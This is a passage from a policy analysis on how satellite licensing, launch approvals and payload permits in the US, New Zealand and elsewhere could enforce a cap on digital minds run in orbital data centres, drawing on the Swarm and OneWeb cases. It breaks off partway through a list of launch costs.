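Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, reports that the FCC considers effects on the environment and on astronomy outside its jurisdiction. The agency also declined to judge whether orbital data centres make commercial sense. It carried out no environmental review. A few weeks before the order, it had voted to exempt satellite licensing from the National Environmental Policy Act (SatNews, *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews*, 2026). SpaceX had argued that a second review would be redundant because other agencies, including the FAA, already apply that law to launches.

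The American Astronomical Society argued that the FCC should protect astronomy "in the absence of another licensing agency" to do so. Astronomers had faced the same problem in July, when the FCC approved the orbital mirror Eärendil-1. Randolph (2026), in *U.S. approval of giant ‘space mirror’ satellite alarms astronomers*, describes that ruling as leaving nobody responsible for light pollution from satellites. Anyone objecting to the number of minds on board would have much less to support their case than astronomers, who have observatories, federal funding and measurements of satellite brightness.

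The FCC was less strict about the benefits it would consider. It said Starmind could attract investment and support American leadership in AI, and its chairman, Brendan Carr, praised the system as infrastructure for computing. These benefits come from the computing and have little to do with radio. If the FCC counts the benefits of orbital computing, it has a harder time explaining why the harms are outside its remit. A future petitioner could make this argument, which seems to be the best one available for getting the FCC to consider digital minds under present law.

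It would probably fail. To approve routine applications quickly, the rules that the FCC (2026) adopted on 22 July set "bright-line criteria" for deciding when an application serves the public interest, and reserve a fuller review for exceptional circumstances. A dispute about the moral standing of software might well be exceptional, but the agency would then have to decide a question it has no expertise in, and it has just refused to decide much easier questions about telescopes.

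### Why a radio regulator became the gate

The FCC assigns radio frequencies to commercial users so that they do not interfere with each other. Satellites have always depended on radio, so almost every private American satellite has needed the FCC's permission. No other agency had general authority over private activity in orbit, and the FCC gradually used its licences to regulate matters only loosely related to radio, including debris. It became the closest thing the United States has to a general licensing office for satellites, although nobody gave it the job of supervising computers in space.

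That history offers some support for using FCC licences to limit computing. If a radio licence can require a company to dispose of its dead satellites, it could in principle require the company to report its chips. But debris can destroy other licensees' satellites, which gives the FCC a practical reason to regulate it. Courts also now give agencies less room to interpret their powers broadly than they did when the debris rules began.

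Some operators can also bypass the FCC. Smith cites a Secure World Foundation list of nine companies planning orbital data centres. Five are American and will need the FCC's approval to communicate with the ground, while the other four can seek radio licences from their own governments. American companies sometimes seek licences abroad too, and in its March filing SpaceX complains in passing about operators "that choose to license overseas".

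### What happens when satellites use lasers

Most satellites carry their main traffic by radio, so a regulator can make them nearly useless by withdrawing their frequencies. Operators of orbital data centres plan to use lasers instead. A laser beam is narrow and does not interfere with radio, so operators do not need the FCC to allocate frequencies. The FCC's rules define radio waves as those below 3,000 gigahertz, and the infrared light that satellite lasers typically use has a frequency more than fifty times higher.

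The start-up Cowboy Space has taken this argument further than SpaceX. Its pending application asks for up to 20,000 satellites in a system named Stampede (New Space Economy, 2026). Lasers would carry traffic between the satellites and to the ground. The company wants only narrow radio channels, 1 to 10 megahertz wide, for tracking and commands during launch, orbit changes, disposal and emergencies.

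Cowboy Space concludes from this that several of the FCC's usual rules should not apply to it. Deployment deadlines and bonds exist to prevent companies from hoarding spectrum, and a system that uses little spectrum cannot hoard much. The same reasoning applies to the procedure that makes rivals for the same frequencies apply together. New Space Economy points out that the FCC could accept all this and still find that 20,000 large satellites raise public-interest issues, such as collisions. But each exemption would leave a government with one fewer condition to which it could attach a limit on computing.

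Starmind depends more on radio than Stampede would. Its data reaches the ground through Starlink, which uses frequencies that the FCC licenses, so the government could put pressure on Starmind through Starlink, though this might cut off many broadband customers. Stampede's customer data need never travel by radio, so a government would have to look for the ground stations that receive the laser beams. Officials can enter these stations, but because clouds block lasers, an operator needs several in places with different weather, and some may be abroad.

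The difference also affects enforcement after launch. According to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*, SpaceX must immediately suspend any Starmind transmission that causes documented harmful interference. If it suspended the backup radio, the computers would keep working and communicating by laser, and the operator would lose only its second way of reaching a satellite in trouble. The FCC's main power is over the company, which has an address, employees and other licences that it could lose.

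A satellite with no radio might need no FCC licence. This could make it easier to stop, because the launch statute, read literally, lets the FAA block a payload on policy grounds where no other licence is required. Few operators are likely to go without a radio, since a satellite that starts to tumble cannot keep a laser pointed at anything and can then be recovered only by radio. The FCC will therefore probably keep a small role in licensing orbital data centres, with less and less reason to ask about anything beyond the emergency radio link.

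### Launch approvals are a tighter limit than the licence

The licence permits a million satellites, but SpaceX still has to launch them. *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit* (Canales, 2026) calculates that the limit Forethought reported in May, about 145 Starship launches a year, still held in November across three sites. SpaceX says its goal of adding 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year would "require thousands of launches per year".

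If SpaceX used all 145 launches for Starmind every year until the final deadline in November 2040, it would make about 2,000 flights, and each would have to carry roughly 490 satellites. If a Starship lifts 150 to 200 tonnes, each satellite could weigh at most about 300 to 400 kilograms, even with no launches to replace satellites that wear out. Cowboy Space, for comparison, expects each of its satellites to weigh 20 to 25 tonnes. SpaceX will need either very small data centres or many more launches than regulators have so far allowed.

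Canales expects a pilot fleet at most. In the four cost models he reviewed, computing in orbit costs roughly 1.5 to over 3 times as much as on Earth. He used to work at Viasat, which petitioned against the licence, but the launch arithmetic does not depend on his judgement. SpaceX could answer that site approvals can rise, as they have before, and that the first deadline requires only one satellite in seven years.

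The FCC's ceiling of a million satellites is too high to restrict anyone for years, so for now launch approvals are the limit that matters for a population cap. How much they limit the population depends on how many minds the hardware on each rocket can run.

### How many minds one launch could carry

Nobody knows how much computing a digital mind needs, but 4 megawatts is a cautious round figure for the computing one Starship flight could put in orbit. Forethought's slower scenario takes 1,095 flights to launch four gigawatts, or a little under 4 megawatts per flight. Other published figures are higher. Cowboy Space expects a megawatt from each 20-to-25-tonne satellite, so a Starship could carry 6 to 10 megawatts' worth if they fitted inside. SpaceX's goal of launching 100 gigawatts a year on "thousands" of flights implies more than 10 megawatts per flight, if "thousands" means fewer than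 10,000.

Estimates of the computing power needed to run a human-like mind usually start from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith thought 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would more likely than not be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and considered 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> a reasonable range. An AI chip that draws about a kilowatt can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. A flight carrying 4 megawatts of such chips would have 4,000 of them, enough by his estimate to run about 4,000 minds at human speed.

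Newer chips raise the number. Nvidia's B200 performs about 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI work. Cowboy Space plans on just under 800 processors per megawatt, or about 1.25 kilowatts each, including their share of everything else on board. At that rate 4 megawatts supplies 3,200 chips, and with B200s:

3,200 × 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> = 7.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second per flight.

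Dividing by the needs of one mind gives the following numbers of human-speed minds per flight:

| Operations per second for one mind | With 4,000 one-kilowatt chips | With 3,200 B200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 400,000 | 720,000 |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 4,000 | 7,200 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 40 | 72 |

Switching chip generations less than doubles the estimated number of digital minds, while uncertainty about how much computation each mind needs changes it ten-thousandfold. An inspector could count every chip on a rocket correctly and still not know whether it carried as many minds as a large block of flats has residents, or as many as a city. The estimate would be higher if digital minds can run on 4-bit arithmetic, which the B200 performs about four times as fast, and lower if the software wastes part of each chip's speed, as most software does.

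Carlsmith was also estimating the computing needed to match the brain's abilities, and copying a particular person's brain in detail might take far more. He gave a probability of under 10% that even matching those abilities needs more than 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second. At that figure, the hardware for a single human-speed mind would fill about 140 flights, nearly all that Starship is currently allowed in a year. A cap on emulations would then need no enforcement for a long time, but at the low end of the range regulators would have to enforce it from the first few launches.

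### Slower minds leave room for more of them

The table assumes every mind runs at human speed, but an operator can choose any speed. At a thousandth of human speed, the flight that carried 7,200 minds could carry 7.2 million. Each would take about two years and nine months to live through one day of its own time. The storage needed for each mind's state eventually sets a limit, but storage is much cheaper than processing.

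Hardware therefore limits the total amount of thinking but not the number of minds. In each calendar year, the 7.2 million slow minds together experience 7,200 subjective years, the same total as the 7,200 fast ones.

What a government wants to limit depends on why it has a cap. If it worries that digital minds might suffer, the total amount of experience is a sensible thing to measure, and the amount of hardware tracks it reasonably well. But a limit on hardware offers almost no protection for elections. If every instance has a vote, one rocket could carry more voters than Denmark has, though each would experience only about a day and a half between elections four years apart. The government would need a rule about who may vote, such as Shulman and Bostrom's proposal that duplicates share their voting power.

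A cap on running instances also needs to define "running". An operator could store a thousand minds and run them one after another, each at full speed for 86 seconds a day. An inspector would find only one mind running at any moment, but a thousand in the day's records. A regulator who could see only the hardware would do better to cap total subjective time per year, which is the same by either count. That cap would still require an estimate of how many operations each subjective second takes, and operators would have a strong incentive to claim a high figure.

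### What a single missed launch would do

If a country caps human-speed minds at a billion and one Starship full of B200s gets past its inspectors, the flight would add 7,200 minds on the middle estimate, exceeding the cap by less than a thousandth of one percent. A regulator that tolerates an excess of a tenth of a percent could miss about 140 such flights. If a mind needs only 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second, the regulator could miss only one.

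A launch check could miss a fair amount of hardware and still help to enforce a cap in the billions, at least while launches remain in the hundreds per year. It would have to miss less if SpaceX came near its goal. A hundred gigawatts of B200s could host about 180 million human-speed minds on the middle estimate, so a company that added this much every year would use up a billion-mind allowance in less than six years. At least nobody could hide the thousands of Starship flights involved.

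A society might forbid anyone to run a copy of a person without that person's consent, or to create minds in order to torment them. A single instance would break such a rule, so small launches matter almost as much as large ones. The 60-kilogram satellite that carried an Nvidia H100 could perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, enough on Carlsmith's middle estimate to run one mind at human speed or ten at a tenth of that speed. To enforce the rule at the launch site, governments would have to inspect every satellite able to hold a powerful chip, on every rocket in every country.

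## Payload checks abroad: the Swarm launch from India and New Zealand's permits

On 12 January 2018 an Indian rocket carried into orbit four satellites from Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, that the FCC had refused to license a month earlier. Nobody who handled the satellites before launch stopped them. Three weeks before the launch, New Zealand had brought into force a law requiring a government permit for every payload, covering both its launch and its operation in space. Swarm's launch shows that a satellite refused by one country can be launched from another. New Zealand's law would make this harder, but it has gaps.

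### How the refused satellites got a ride

Swarm planned a cheap satellite network for sensors and other small devices. Each of its SpaceBEE satellites measured 10 by 10 by 2.8 centimetres, so four fitted into the space of one standard CubeSat. The FCC dismissed Swarm's application on 12 December 2017. In a letter quoted by SpaceNews, it said that satellites so thin were too hard to track, so other operators would have trouble avoiding them. Swarm had fitted GPS units and radar reflectors, and it later told the FCC that the American military had tracked all four satellites without a gap, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Swarm Asks FCC for Permission to Have Its Rogue Satellites Phone Home*. The FCC may have been too cautious, but Swarm still launched without a licence.

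An American company that books a foreign rocket appears to need no FAA payload review, so the FCC's refusal was the main American obstacle to the flight. Swarm booked its launch through Spaceflight Industries, a Seattle broker for small-satellite launches. Spaceflight told customers that licensing was their responsibility but did not make sure they had licenses. Its president, Curt Blake, told SpaceNews he had thought of this as "sort of a self-regulation function".

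A spokeswoman told GeekWire that Spaceflight, the broker, had not known of the refusal. Digital Trends reports that Spaceflight received an assurance by email days before the launch that approval was imminent. Blake later said that Swarm had misrepresented its regulatory status.

The rocket belonged to the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO). ISRO's launch materials described the SpaceBEEs as communications and data-relay satellites and did not name their owner. It is unclear whether Indian officials asked about an American licence. GeekWire notes that another American start-up had a prototype on the same rocket under confidentiality similar to Swarm's.

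Swarm exchanged signals with the satellites for more than a week through ground stations in the state of Georgia. The FCC reacted on 7 March, 54 days after the launch, when an official emailed the company to say that the agency had set aside Swarm's permission for another group of satellites. The email (Serafini, 2018, *STA 0026-EX-ST-2018 Grant Set Aside*) mentions an "apparent unauthorized launch". IEEE Spectrum broke the story two days later. The FCC's order closing the case, *In the Matter of Swarm Technologies, Inc* (2018), records that Swarm admitted the launch only after the agency had discovered it.

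The SpaceBEEs failed a size standard that could be checked with a ruler. The people who loaded them onto the rocket could see how thin they were, but had no reason to know that the FCC objected. A message from the US government might have prevented the launch, but a closer inspection in India would not have. A satellite full of AI chips would be harder to catch, because someone would have to look inside it as well as know that it had been refused a license.

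### What the FCC asked of brokers and rocket companies

Swarm settled the case in December 2018. It admitted breaking the law, paid $900,000 and accepted a five-year compliance plan. For 36 months it also had to tell the FCC before each launch which rocket it would use, the launch site and who was arranging the flight, according to Henry (2018) in *FCC Fines Swarm $900,000 for Unauthorized Smallsat Launch*. The first report was due within five days of buying a ride or within 45 days of the flight, and another was due when Swarm shipped the satellites to be fitted to the rocket, according to Behind the Black's *FCC fines company $900K for unapproved satellite launch*. This timing is sensible because a regulator can still stop the satellite at either point.

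FCC Commissioner Michael O'Rielly doubted that the fine was large enough to deter anyone and put more faith in the bad publicity (*Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly*). The delay probably hurt Swarm more. The FCC had withdrawn its permission for four larger satellites that were due to fly with the launch company Rocket Lab, and Swarm missed a ride to orbit while the agency deliberated. A company that regularly needs licences has good reason to avoid such a delay, but an operator that wants to put a single computer into orbit has much less to lose.

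In a public notice to the industry in April 2018, the FCC warned launch companies that they might have to remove an unlicensed satellite from a rocket even after fitting it, which could disrupt the launch for the rocket's other customers. Henry (2018), in *FCC Issues Warning in Wake of Swarm's Unauthorized Launch*, reports that the agency also urged "particular caution" about customers who start looking for another country's approval shortly before a launch. Satellite operators often compare regulators early in a project, but a late search may mean that the first regulator is about to refuse. According to the law firm Keller and Heckman (2018), the FCC also clarified that an operator needs its authorization before launch even if the operator has disabled every transmitter on board.

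The FCC had no direct authority over ISRO, and its warning worked mainly through companies that wanted to stay on good terms with the commission. According to IEEE Spectrum, Spaceflight began to check its customers' licences, and Blake told a conference in June 2018 that the company would not put an unlicensed satellite on a rocket again.

Rideshare flights need this kind of paperwork check because they carry so many customers. Swarm's next three satellites, which the FCC had licensed, flew in December 2018 on a SpaceX rocket with 61 others. A broker can reasonably ask whether each of the 64 satellites has a licence. It has neither the staff nor the legal authority to decide whether any of them contain more computing hardware than their owners admit, so it depends on a government having checked that.

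### New Zealand's permit for every payload

By 2025 New Zealand ranked third in the world for orbital launches, according to the law firm HGM Legal. Most of its launches are by Rocket Lab, an American company whose New Zealand subsidiary runs a launch site on the Mahia Peninsula. Rocket Lab's Electron rocket lifts only about 300 kilograms, far too little for large-scale orbital computing but enough for several satellites like the 60-kilogram one that carried an Nvidia H100.

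New Zealand's *Outer Space and High-altitude Activities Act 2017* forbids anyone to launch a payload from the country, or to book its launch, unless the payload has a permit. New Zealanders and companies formed under New Zealand law need a permit even when they launch from abroad. If American law had a similar rule, Swarm would have needed a payload permit from its own government to launch its satellites from India.

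A company that launches without a permit risks a fine of up to NZ$250,000, and an individual risks a year in prison. A court can also take up to three times the commercial gain. The launch company must be satisfied, on reasonable grounds, that someone holds a New Zealand permit for each payload on its rocket, so it cannot leave that check to its customers as Spaceflight did. But the Act does not require it to check whether a foreign customer also has a licence at home.

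Applicants send a form to the New Zealand Space Agency, part of the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE). The agency assesses the application with help from other departments and makes a recommendation to the Minister for Space, who decides, according to MBIE's *Apply for a licence or permit*. The minister must first consult the ministers responsible for the intelligence services, and must refuse if the Prime Minister certifies that the payload poses a significant risk to national security. The law sets no deadline for a decision. The government also monitors payloads after launch, according to MBIE's *Process to launch a payload*.

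In its *Application Guidance*, MBIE asks what the satellite is for, who owns 10% or more of the applicant, which ground stations will communicate with the satellite and whether a third party will control any important part of its work. If the satellite is part of a larger system, the applicant must give the system's planned size and the number of satellites already working. An official enforcing a population cap would want that figure, and the FAA's published list of required information does not include it. Under the guidance, a payload on another company's spacecraft also needs a permit, so an operator could not avoid review by renting space on one.

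Under the guidance, applicants give a general description of the onboard data-handling and power systems, but not of the software that will run. The power system sets a rough upper limit on computing. At Cowboy Space's figure of 1.25 kilowatts per processor, a satellite with 10 kilowatts of solar power can run about eight processors continuously, regardless of what its owner declares. An inspector could measure solar panels more easily than identify chips inside a sealed case. The limit on computing would rise, however, as chips became more efficient.

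### What New Zealand refuses

An applicant must take reasonable steps to operate the payload safely, have a plan for limiting debris and respect the country's international obligations. The minister may still refuse if not satisfied that operating the payload would be in the national interest. The Act lets the minister weigh economic benefits, risks to security, safety and foreign relations, and "any other matters that the Minister considers relevant".

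The cabinet has narrowed this discretion by naming four kinds of payload that New Zealand will not permit. MBIE's *National interest* lists them. The first is payloads that contribute to nuclear weapons programmes. The others are payloads whose intended end use would harm or interfere with spacecraft or Earth-based space systems, support military or intelligence operations contrary to government policy, or cause serious or irreversible environmental harm. Payloads with national security uses are otherwise acceptable, and the minister has approved some.

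It is unclear whether New Zealand has ever refused a payload. MBIE publishes summaries of the permits it grants, such as one from May 2026 for a Rocket Lab satellite called LOXSAT, but a refusal would not necessarily appear in them. An official told the Gisborne Herald that the government would not now decline, on national interest grounds, any payload it had already permitted. That could mean the minister's test is lenient, or that companies with doubtful payloads talk to the agency first and never apply.

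In 2022 the government's advisory committee on disarmament and arms control objected that New Zealand relied on applicants to be truthful about what their sealed payloads contained. It also asked how MBIE could be sure that a satellite's use would not change later, according to RNZ's *National appears to abandon plans to streamline space launch permits* (2024). The committee wanted officials to examine potential uses as well as intended ones. Its concern was military use, but its advice suits general-purpose chips even better, since almost any of them could run a digital mind.

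Enforcement officers have the power to enter a launch site, inspect or test a payload at the operator's expense, and seize it. The committee complained, however, that the permit process relied too heavily on applicants' word.

New Zealand has since loosened some of its rules and tightened others. In September 2024 the government published a space strategy that spares companies a whole new approval each time they adjust their technology. That is sensible for a redesigned antenna, but under a population cap it would be risky if it let an operator swap in newer chips, since a B200 does more than twice the work of the H100 it replaces. In July 2025 Parliament tightened the law on ground equipment. Anyone who operates equipment in New Zealand to track, control or communicate with spacecraft now generally needs an authorization, and must have arrangements for verifying who its customers are and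 what they do. The minister can forbid a station to serve a particular customer. In serious cases the minister can also order the owner to sell the equipment, and can have its electricity cut off in the meantime.

The 2025 rules define communication as sending or receiving information and do not mention radio, so they seem to cover laser ground stations. They apply to ground stations wherever the satellites they serve were launched. However, they exempt household equipment such as satellite internet terminals, which a customer could use to reach an orbital data centre.

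### American influence over New Zealand's launch site

New Zealand decides which payloads fly from its territory, but it shares control of Rocket Lab's launch site with the United States. Rocket Lab is an American company, so it needs the FAA's permission wherever it launches. In October 2023, the FAA authorized it to resume flights from New Zealand.

The two governments also signed a technology safeguards agreement in June 2016. In such an agreement, a country that hosts American rockets or satellites promises to stop outsiders from studying or copying them. American export rules treat this equipment as sensitive, so companies would struggle to get permission to send it abroad without this promise.

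New Zealand's Act puts the agreement into practice by letting the minister reserve areas for work on American rockets and spacecraft. A New Zealand enforcement officer may enter these areas on official duties only with the American participants' authorization. The Act also lets the minister close off a crash site so that nobody can photograph or sample the wreckage without permission.

These rules conflict with the power to inspect payloads. An enforcement officer who wants to count the chips in an American satellite may need American consent to enter the room. The Act provides a way around this, perhaps by accident, because police constables can enter the reserved areas without American authorization and use the same inspection powers as enforcement officers. The minister could also refuse a permit until the owner allowed an inspection.

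If the US government supported a population cap, agreements like this one would help it extend the cap abroad, because it could refuse to let American rockets or satellites go to a launch site that ignored it. If only New Zealand wanted a cap, the agreement would make it harder for New Zealand to see what was inside American satellites. Britain, Australia and Norway have signed similar agreements, so a company that took an American rocket to one of them for better terms would still be subject to American rules. The agreements would not affect a company whose rocket and satellite contained no American technology.

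### Payload tests in other launch states

Britain's test resembles New Zealand's. Under the Space Industry Act 2018, the regulator considers the national interest, national security, treaty obligations and whether the applicant is fit to hold a licence. Japan's Space Activities Act of 2016 addresses purpose more directly. Before licensing a satellite, the government must find that the satellite's purpose and manner of use are consistent with the country's basic space law and do not threaten public safety.

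China's 2002 interim rules cover civil launches from Chinese territory and Chinese-owned satellites launched from elsewhere, and they protect national security. India had no general space law when it launched Swarm's satellites. It has since set up IN-SPACe, a government body that authorizes private launches and satellites.

The EU Space Act, which the European Commission proposed in June 2025, focuses on collisions, cybersecurity and environmental effects. It would apply to both European operators and foreign ones that sell services in the European Union. A population cap could apply in the same way, so that an operator that launched elsewhere to escape the cap would lose its European customers.

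None of these laws makes onboard computing a reason for refusal. Japan could probably consider it without changing its statute, because computing is the purpose of an orbital data centre. Britain could treat a breach of a national population cap as contrary to the national interest. The European proposal would need new provisions.

### Whether New Zealand's permit could include a limit on minds

New Zealand could apply a mind-hosting rule through its existing permits more easily than the United States could through the FAA's payload review. The cabinet could add unlicensed mind-hosting computers to its list of forbidden payloads without waiting for Parliament. A moral reason might be enough, since one of the cabinet's principles is that authorized space activities should reflect New Zealand's "values and interests". The FAA has no comparable ground for rejecting a payload. An operator could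 still argue in court that the minister had interpreted the national interest too broadly, so a clear statute would be safer.

The permit system also handles uncertainty about an operator's intentions better than a ban modelled on the American advertising ban, which would be hard to apply when those intentions are unclear. New Zealand's minister can ask an applicant for any information needed to decide, and can refuse a permit just because the government cannot verify the answer. The burden of proof therefore falls on the operator, who knows what the satellite contains. Applied strictly, this power could keep almost every powerful AI satellite on the ground, because nobody can prove in advance what software a general-purpose computer will run. The minister would need to decide what evidence was good enough, such as an independent count of the chips and a way to audit their use.

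The permit still applies after launch because it covers operation in space. RNZ reports that MBIE recommended that permits for two companies' imaging satellites forbid the sale of pictures to anyone under sanctions or on New Zealand's list of terrorists. A data-centre permit could similarly forbid the operator to run minds for customers without a hosting licence. The minister can also change a permit if the national interest requires it, so a new cap could apply to satellites already in orbit.

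A permit holder needs the minister's approval to transfer the permit or come under new control. This makes it harder to escape a cap by selling a satellite in orbit, although a buyer abroad might ignore the requirement. Breaking a permit condition is a crime in New Zealand, and the Act makes it an extraditable offence under the country's treaties with other members of the Liability Convention. The maximum sentence is only one year, however, so few governments would seek extradition.

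New Zealand's payload checks also have weaknesses. When deciding on a launch licence, the minister can consider whether the applicant is a "fit and proper person", which includes its record of obeying regulators. The payload permit has no such test, so the minister could raise a history like Swarm's only under the general heading of national interest. New Zealand also has a commercial incentive to approve payloads, since economic benefit counts in an applicant's favour. If it refuses, Rocket Lab's American arm can fly the satellite from the United States, and RNZ (2024) reports that launches there do not need New Zealand's approval.

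### What launch states would have to tell each other

New Zealand's minister can already treat a foreign licence as meeting some or all of the tests for a permit, and the permit holder must then report if the foreign licence changes or lapses. This saves duplicate work when another country has approved the applicant, but an applicant can still keep quiet about a refusal, as Swarm did with Spaceflight.

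To close that gap, launch states would have to notify each other of their refusals. Each notice would need to name the applicant and its main owners, since a company could reapply through a subsidiary. It would also need to describe the satellite well enough for someone to recognise it under another name. Notices would have to go out quickly, because Swarm's launch came only 31 days after its refusal, and a monthly exchange between governments might have missed it.

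Each notice would also need to give the reason for refusal. The FCC turned down Swarm's thin satellites in 2017 and licensed three others in 2018, so a company that has fixed a problem should not be shut out of every launch site. Governments can also reasonably disagree, especially about digital minds. The Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, offers a workable model. Members notify each other when they refuse a sale and consult before approving an essentially identical one, so each country still makes its own decision but knows about the earlier refusal.

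A population cap would also need shared totals. Suppose five launch states each allow an operator to put a thousand AI chips in orbit. An operator could launch five thousand chips by using all five states, without breaking any state's rule or being refused by any of them. The states would need a common register that recorded each operator's computing capacity at launch and removed that capacity when a satellite failed or burned up. The United Nations register would not be enough, because states generally report a satellite to it after launch and do not have to say what computers it carries.

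Companies would object to some of this sharing. Orbital data-centre firms compete on the number and type of chips they can fly, and start-ups such as Swarm sometimes hide even their names until launch. MBIE treats applications as confidential, though New Zealand's freedom-of-information law may require their release. States could address much of the objection if regulators shared capacity figures and refusals only with each other, and told rocket companies and brokers only yes or no for each satellite. A no would have been enough to stop Spaceflight in January 2018, since the company said it would never knowingly launch a satellite that the FCC had refused.

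## OneWeb in 2022 and the power of launch companies

On 4 March 2022, Russia refused to launch 36 satellites that were already on the launch pad for OneWeb, a London company building a broadband network in orbit. The refusal took effect at once, but OneWeb was launching again within eight months because companies in India and the United States were willing to sell it launches. An operator whose satellites need SpaceX's Starship might not find a substitute.

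### The refusal at Baikonur

When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, OneWeb had 428 of a planned 648 satellites in orbit. It bought its launches from the French company Arianespace, which used Russian Soyuz rockets. The fourteenth of 19 flights was due to leave Baikonur, the Russian-run launch site in Kazakhstan, eight days after the invasion.

On 2 March, hours after the rocket reached the pad, Dmitry Rogozin, the head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, set two conditions for the launch. OneWeb had to guarantee that nobody would use its satellites for military purposes, and the British government had to give up its stake in the company. Britain had paid $500 million for that stake, which Fortune (2022) put at 45%, as part of OneWeb's rescue from bankruptcy. The British business secretary rejected the demand the same day, according to Spaceflight Now's *Russia issues ultimatum to UK government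 over OneWeb launch*, and Rogozin gave OneWeb two days to think. Rogozin said Russia had already received full payment for the flight.

OneWeb's board suspended launches from Baikonur on 3 March. A Russian state commission then ordered the rocket off the pad, put the satellites in storage and stopped work on all later flights. *State Commission cancelled OneWeb satellites launch from Baikonur Cosmodrome* (2022), a statement from Glavkosmos, the Roscosmos subsidiary that sold the launches, gives Russia's reasons. In 2018 and 2019, Russia had received guarantees about how the satellites would be used, and Arianespace thought those guarantees were still good enough. Glavkosmos disagreed, and pointed out that OneWeb's website offered the network to armed forces.

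The complaint had some basis, since OneWeb had agreed in 2021 to provide services to American and European militaries. A OneWeb executive, quoted by Fortune, said he was surprised by the demand because satellites so often have both civilian and military users. A government enforcing a population cap would have the same difficulty with general-purpose chips.

The demand that Britain sell its shares had little to do with how anyone would use the satellites. Whoever can stop a rocket on the pad can bargain for unrelated concessions, and the customer has little time to find an alternative. This is a good reason to require written grounds for a refusal and a right to challenge it, as American launch law does.

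Russia had no comparable power over the 428 satellites it had already launched. They could provide broadband in Alaska, Canada and northern Europe, and OneWeb remained free to sell that service to armed forces. A government can stop a network from growing by refusing further launches, but this doesn't stop the satellites already in orbit from operating.

### What the refusal cost OneWeb

Russia refused the launch after OneWeb had shipped the satellites, so it also kept them. Advanced Television's *Russia seeks OneWeb swap for Soyuz parts* reports that Russia tried to exchange them for rocket parts. The space journalist Leonard David reports that the satellites were worth about $50 million and that OneWeb's chief executive, Neil Masterson, eventually stopped trying to recover them. If Russia had refused before they were shipped, OneWeb could have sent them to another launch site.

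OneWeb recorded losses totalling $229.2 million on the cancelled launch, the postponed ones, the missing satellites and some of the launch insurance, in a year when its revenue was $9.6 million. OneWeb's *Consolidated Financial Statements* show that it wrote off $272.3 million of property and $1.0 million of prepayments, then subtracted $44.1 million, mostly for bills and other obligations on launches that would no longer happen. The next year it recovered $34.2 million as a supplier credit and found a use for $5.8 million of equipment it had written off.

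A start-up without wealthy shareholders might not have survived this. OneWeb's owners, who included the British government and the Indian telecoms group Bharti, kept it going.

### How OneWeb found other rockets

In March 2022 OneWeb's alternatives looked poor. America's United Launch Alliance had sold all its remaining Atlas 5 rockets, and its next model, Vulcan, was not ready. Europe's Ariane 5 was fully booked until retirement, Ariane 6 was still in development, and Vega was too small. SpaceX had rockets, but its Starlink network competed with OneWeb. An Indian rocket was a possibility because of Bharti, but nobody knew when one would be free.

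Within a month of Russia's cancellation, OneWeb announced a deal with SpaceX. It also bought two launches from NewSpace India, the commercial arm of India's space agency, which had not originally been a candidate, according to The Space Review. Preparing satellites for an unfamiliar rocket usually takes about a year, but OneWeb's chief technology officer said his team had done it in under six months. The first Indian flight carried 36 satellites and took off on 22 October 2022, 232 days after the cancelled launch had been due. OneWeb completed its network by the end of March 2023, using three SpaceX flights and two Indian ones.

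OneWeb paid a high price to launch quickly. Spaceflight Now's *OneWeb celebrates successful launch on Indian rocket* gives a price of around $240 million for the two Indian flights. The first carried 5.8 tonnes, including the frame that held the satellites, so at half the total price, OneWeb paid about $20,700 per kilogram.

In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that SpaceX had asked OneWeb and another satellite company, Kepler, to share their radio frequencies before it agreed to launch for them. Gizmodo dates the request to OneWeb to 2022, during the launch negotiations. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and neither SpaceX nor OneWeb immediately answered questions about it, according to Business Standard's *SpaceX uses dominance to push rivals to use wireless via Starlink* (2024). If the report is accurate, SpaceX wanted a commercial concession as well as money from OneWeb,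 which had escaped the political conditions of its previous launch provider.

OneWeb recovered quickly because neither the United States nor India shared Russia's objection. If both had refused, the company would probably have had to wait for Ariane 6. Likewise, if one launch state enforced a population cap by refusing to launch a satellite full of digital minds, the operator would lose some months and money. A much longer delay would require every state with a suitable rocket and room on it to refuse.

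### How concentrated the launch market is

The United States made about two-thirds of the world's launches in 2025, by its Department of Transportation's count, and China made most of the rest. Forethought puts SpaceX's Falcon 9 at 165 launches that year, up from about 25 in 2020, so one type of rocket accounted for roughly half the world total.

SpaceX's share is larger by mass than by number of launches. Rocket Lab's Electron lifts about 300 kilograms and a Falcon 9 more than 15 tonnes, yet each flight counts as one launch. On 5 March 2026 an Electron delivered a single satellite to orbit, a day after SpaceX launched 29. Milbank's *Space Business Review* (2026) lists 13 Starlink flights that month, which launched 353 satellites in total.

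Many more countries can reach orbit than one would guess from these figures. China, Russia, India, Japan, South Korea and Israel have their own rockets, as do Iran and North Korea, which are under sanctions. European governments launch jointly from French Guiana. Some of this capability depends on other countries, as Europe found in 2022. It owned a Soyuz launch pad in French Guiana, but the rockets and the technicians who prepared them were Russian. When Roscosmos withdrew its staff, European navigation satellites were left without a rocket to launch them.

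A market can be concentrated because only a few suppliers can do the job, or because one supplier is much cheaper than the rest. A customer refused by one supplier can pay more to launch with another, as OneWeb did in India, but cannot launch if no other supplier can do the job.

Orbital computing falls into both categories, depending on its scale. A minimum mass for the hardware comes from Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, a study by a researcher at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He estimates that a space data centre weighs about 40 kilograms for each kilowatt of computing power, including solar panels and radiators. On Carlsmith's middle estimate, a human-speed mind running on B200 chips needs about 0.56 kilowatts, and therefore about 22 kilograms in orbit. Launching it would cost:

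- about $460,000 at the price OneWeb paid in India;
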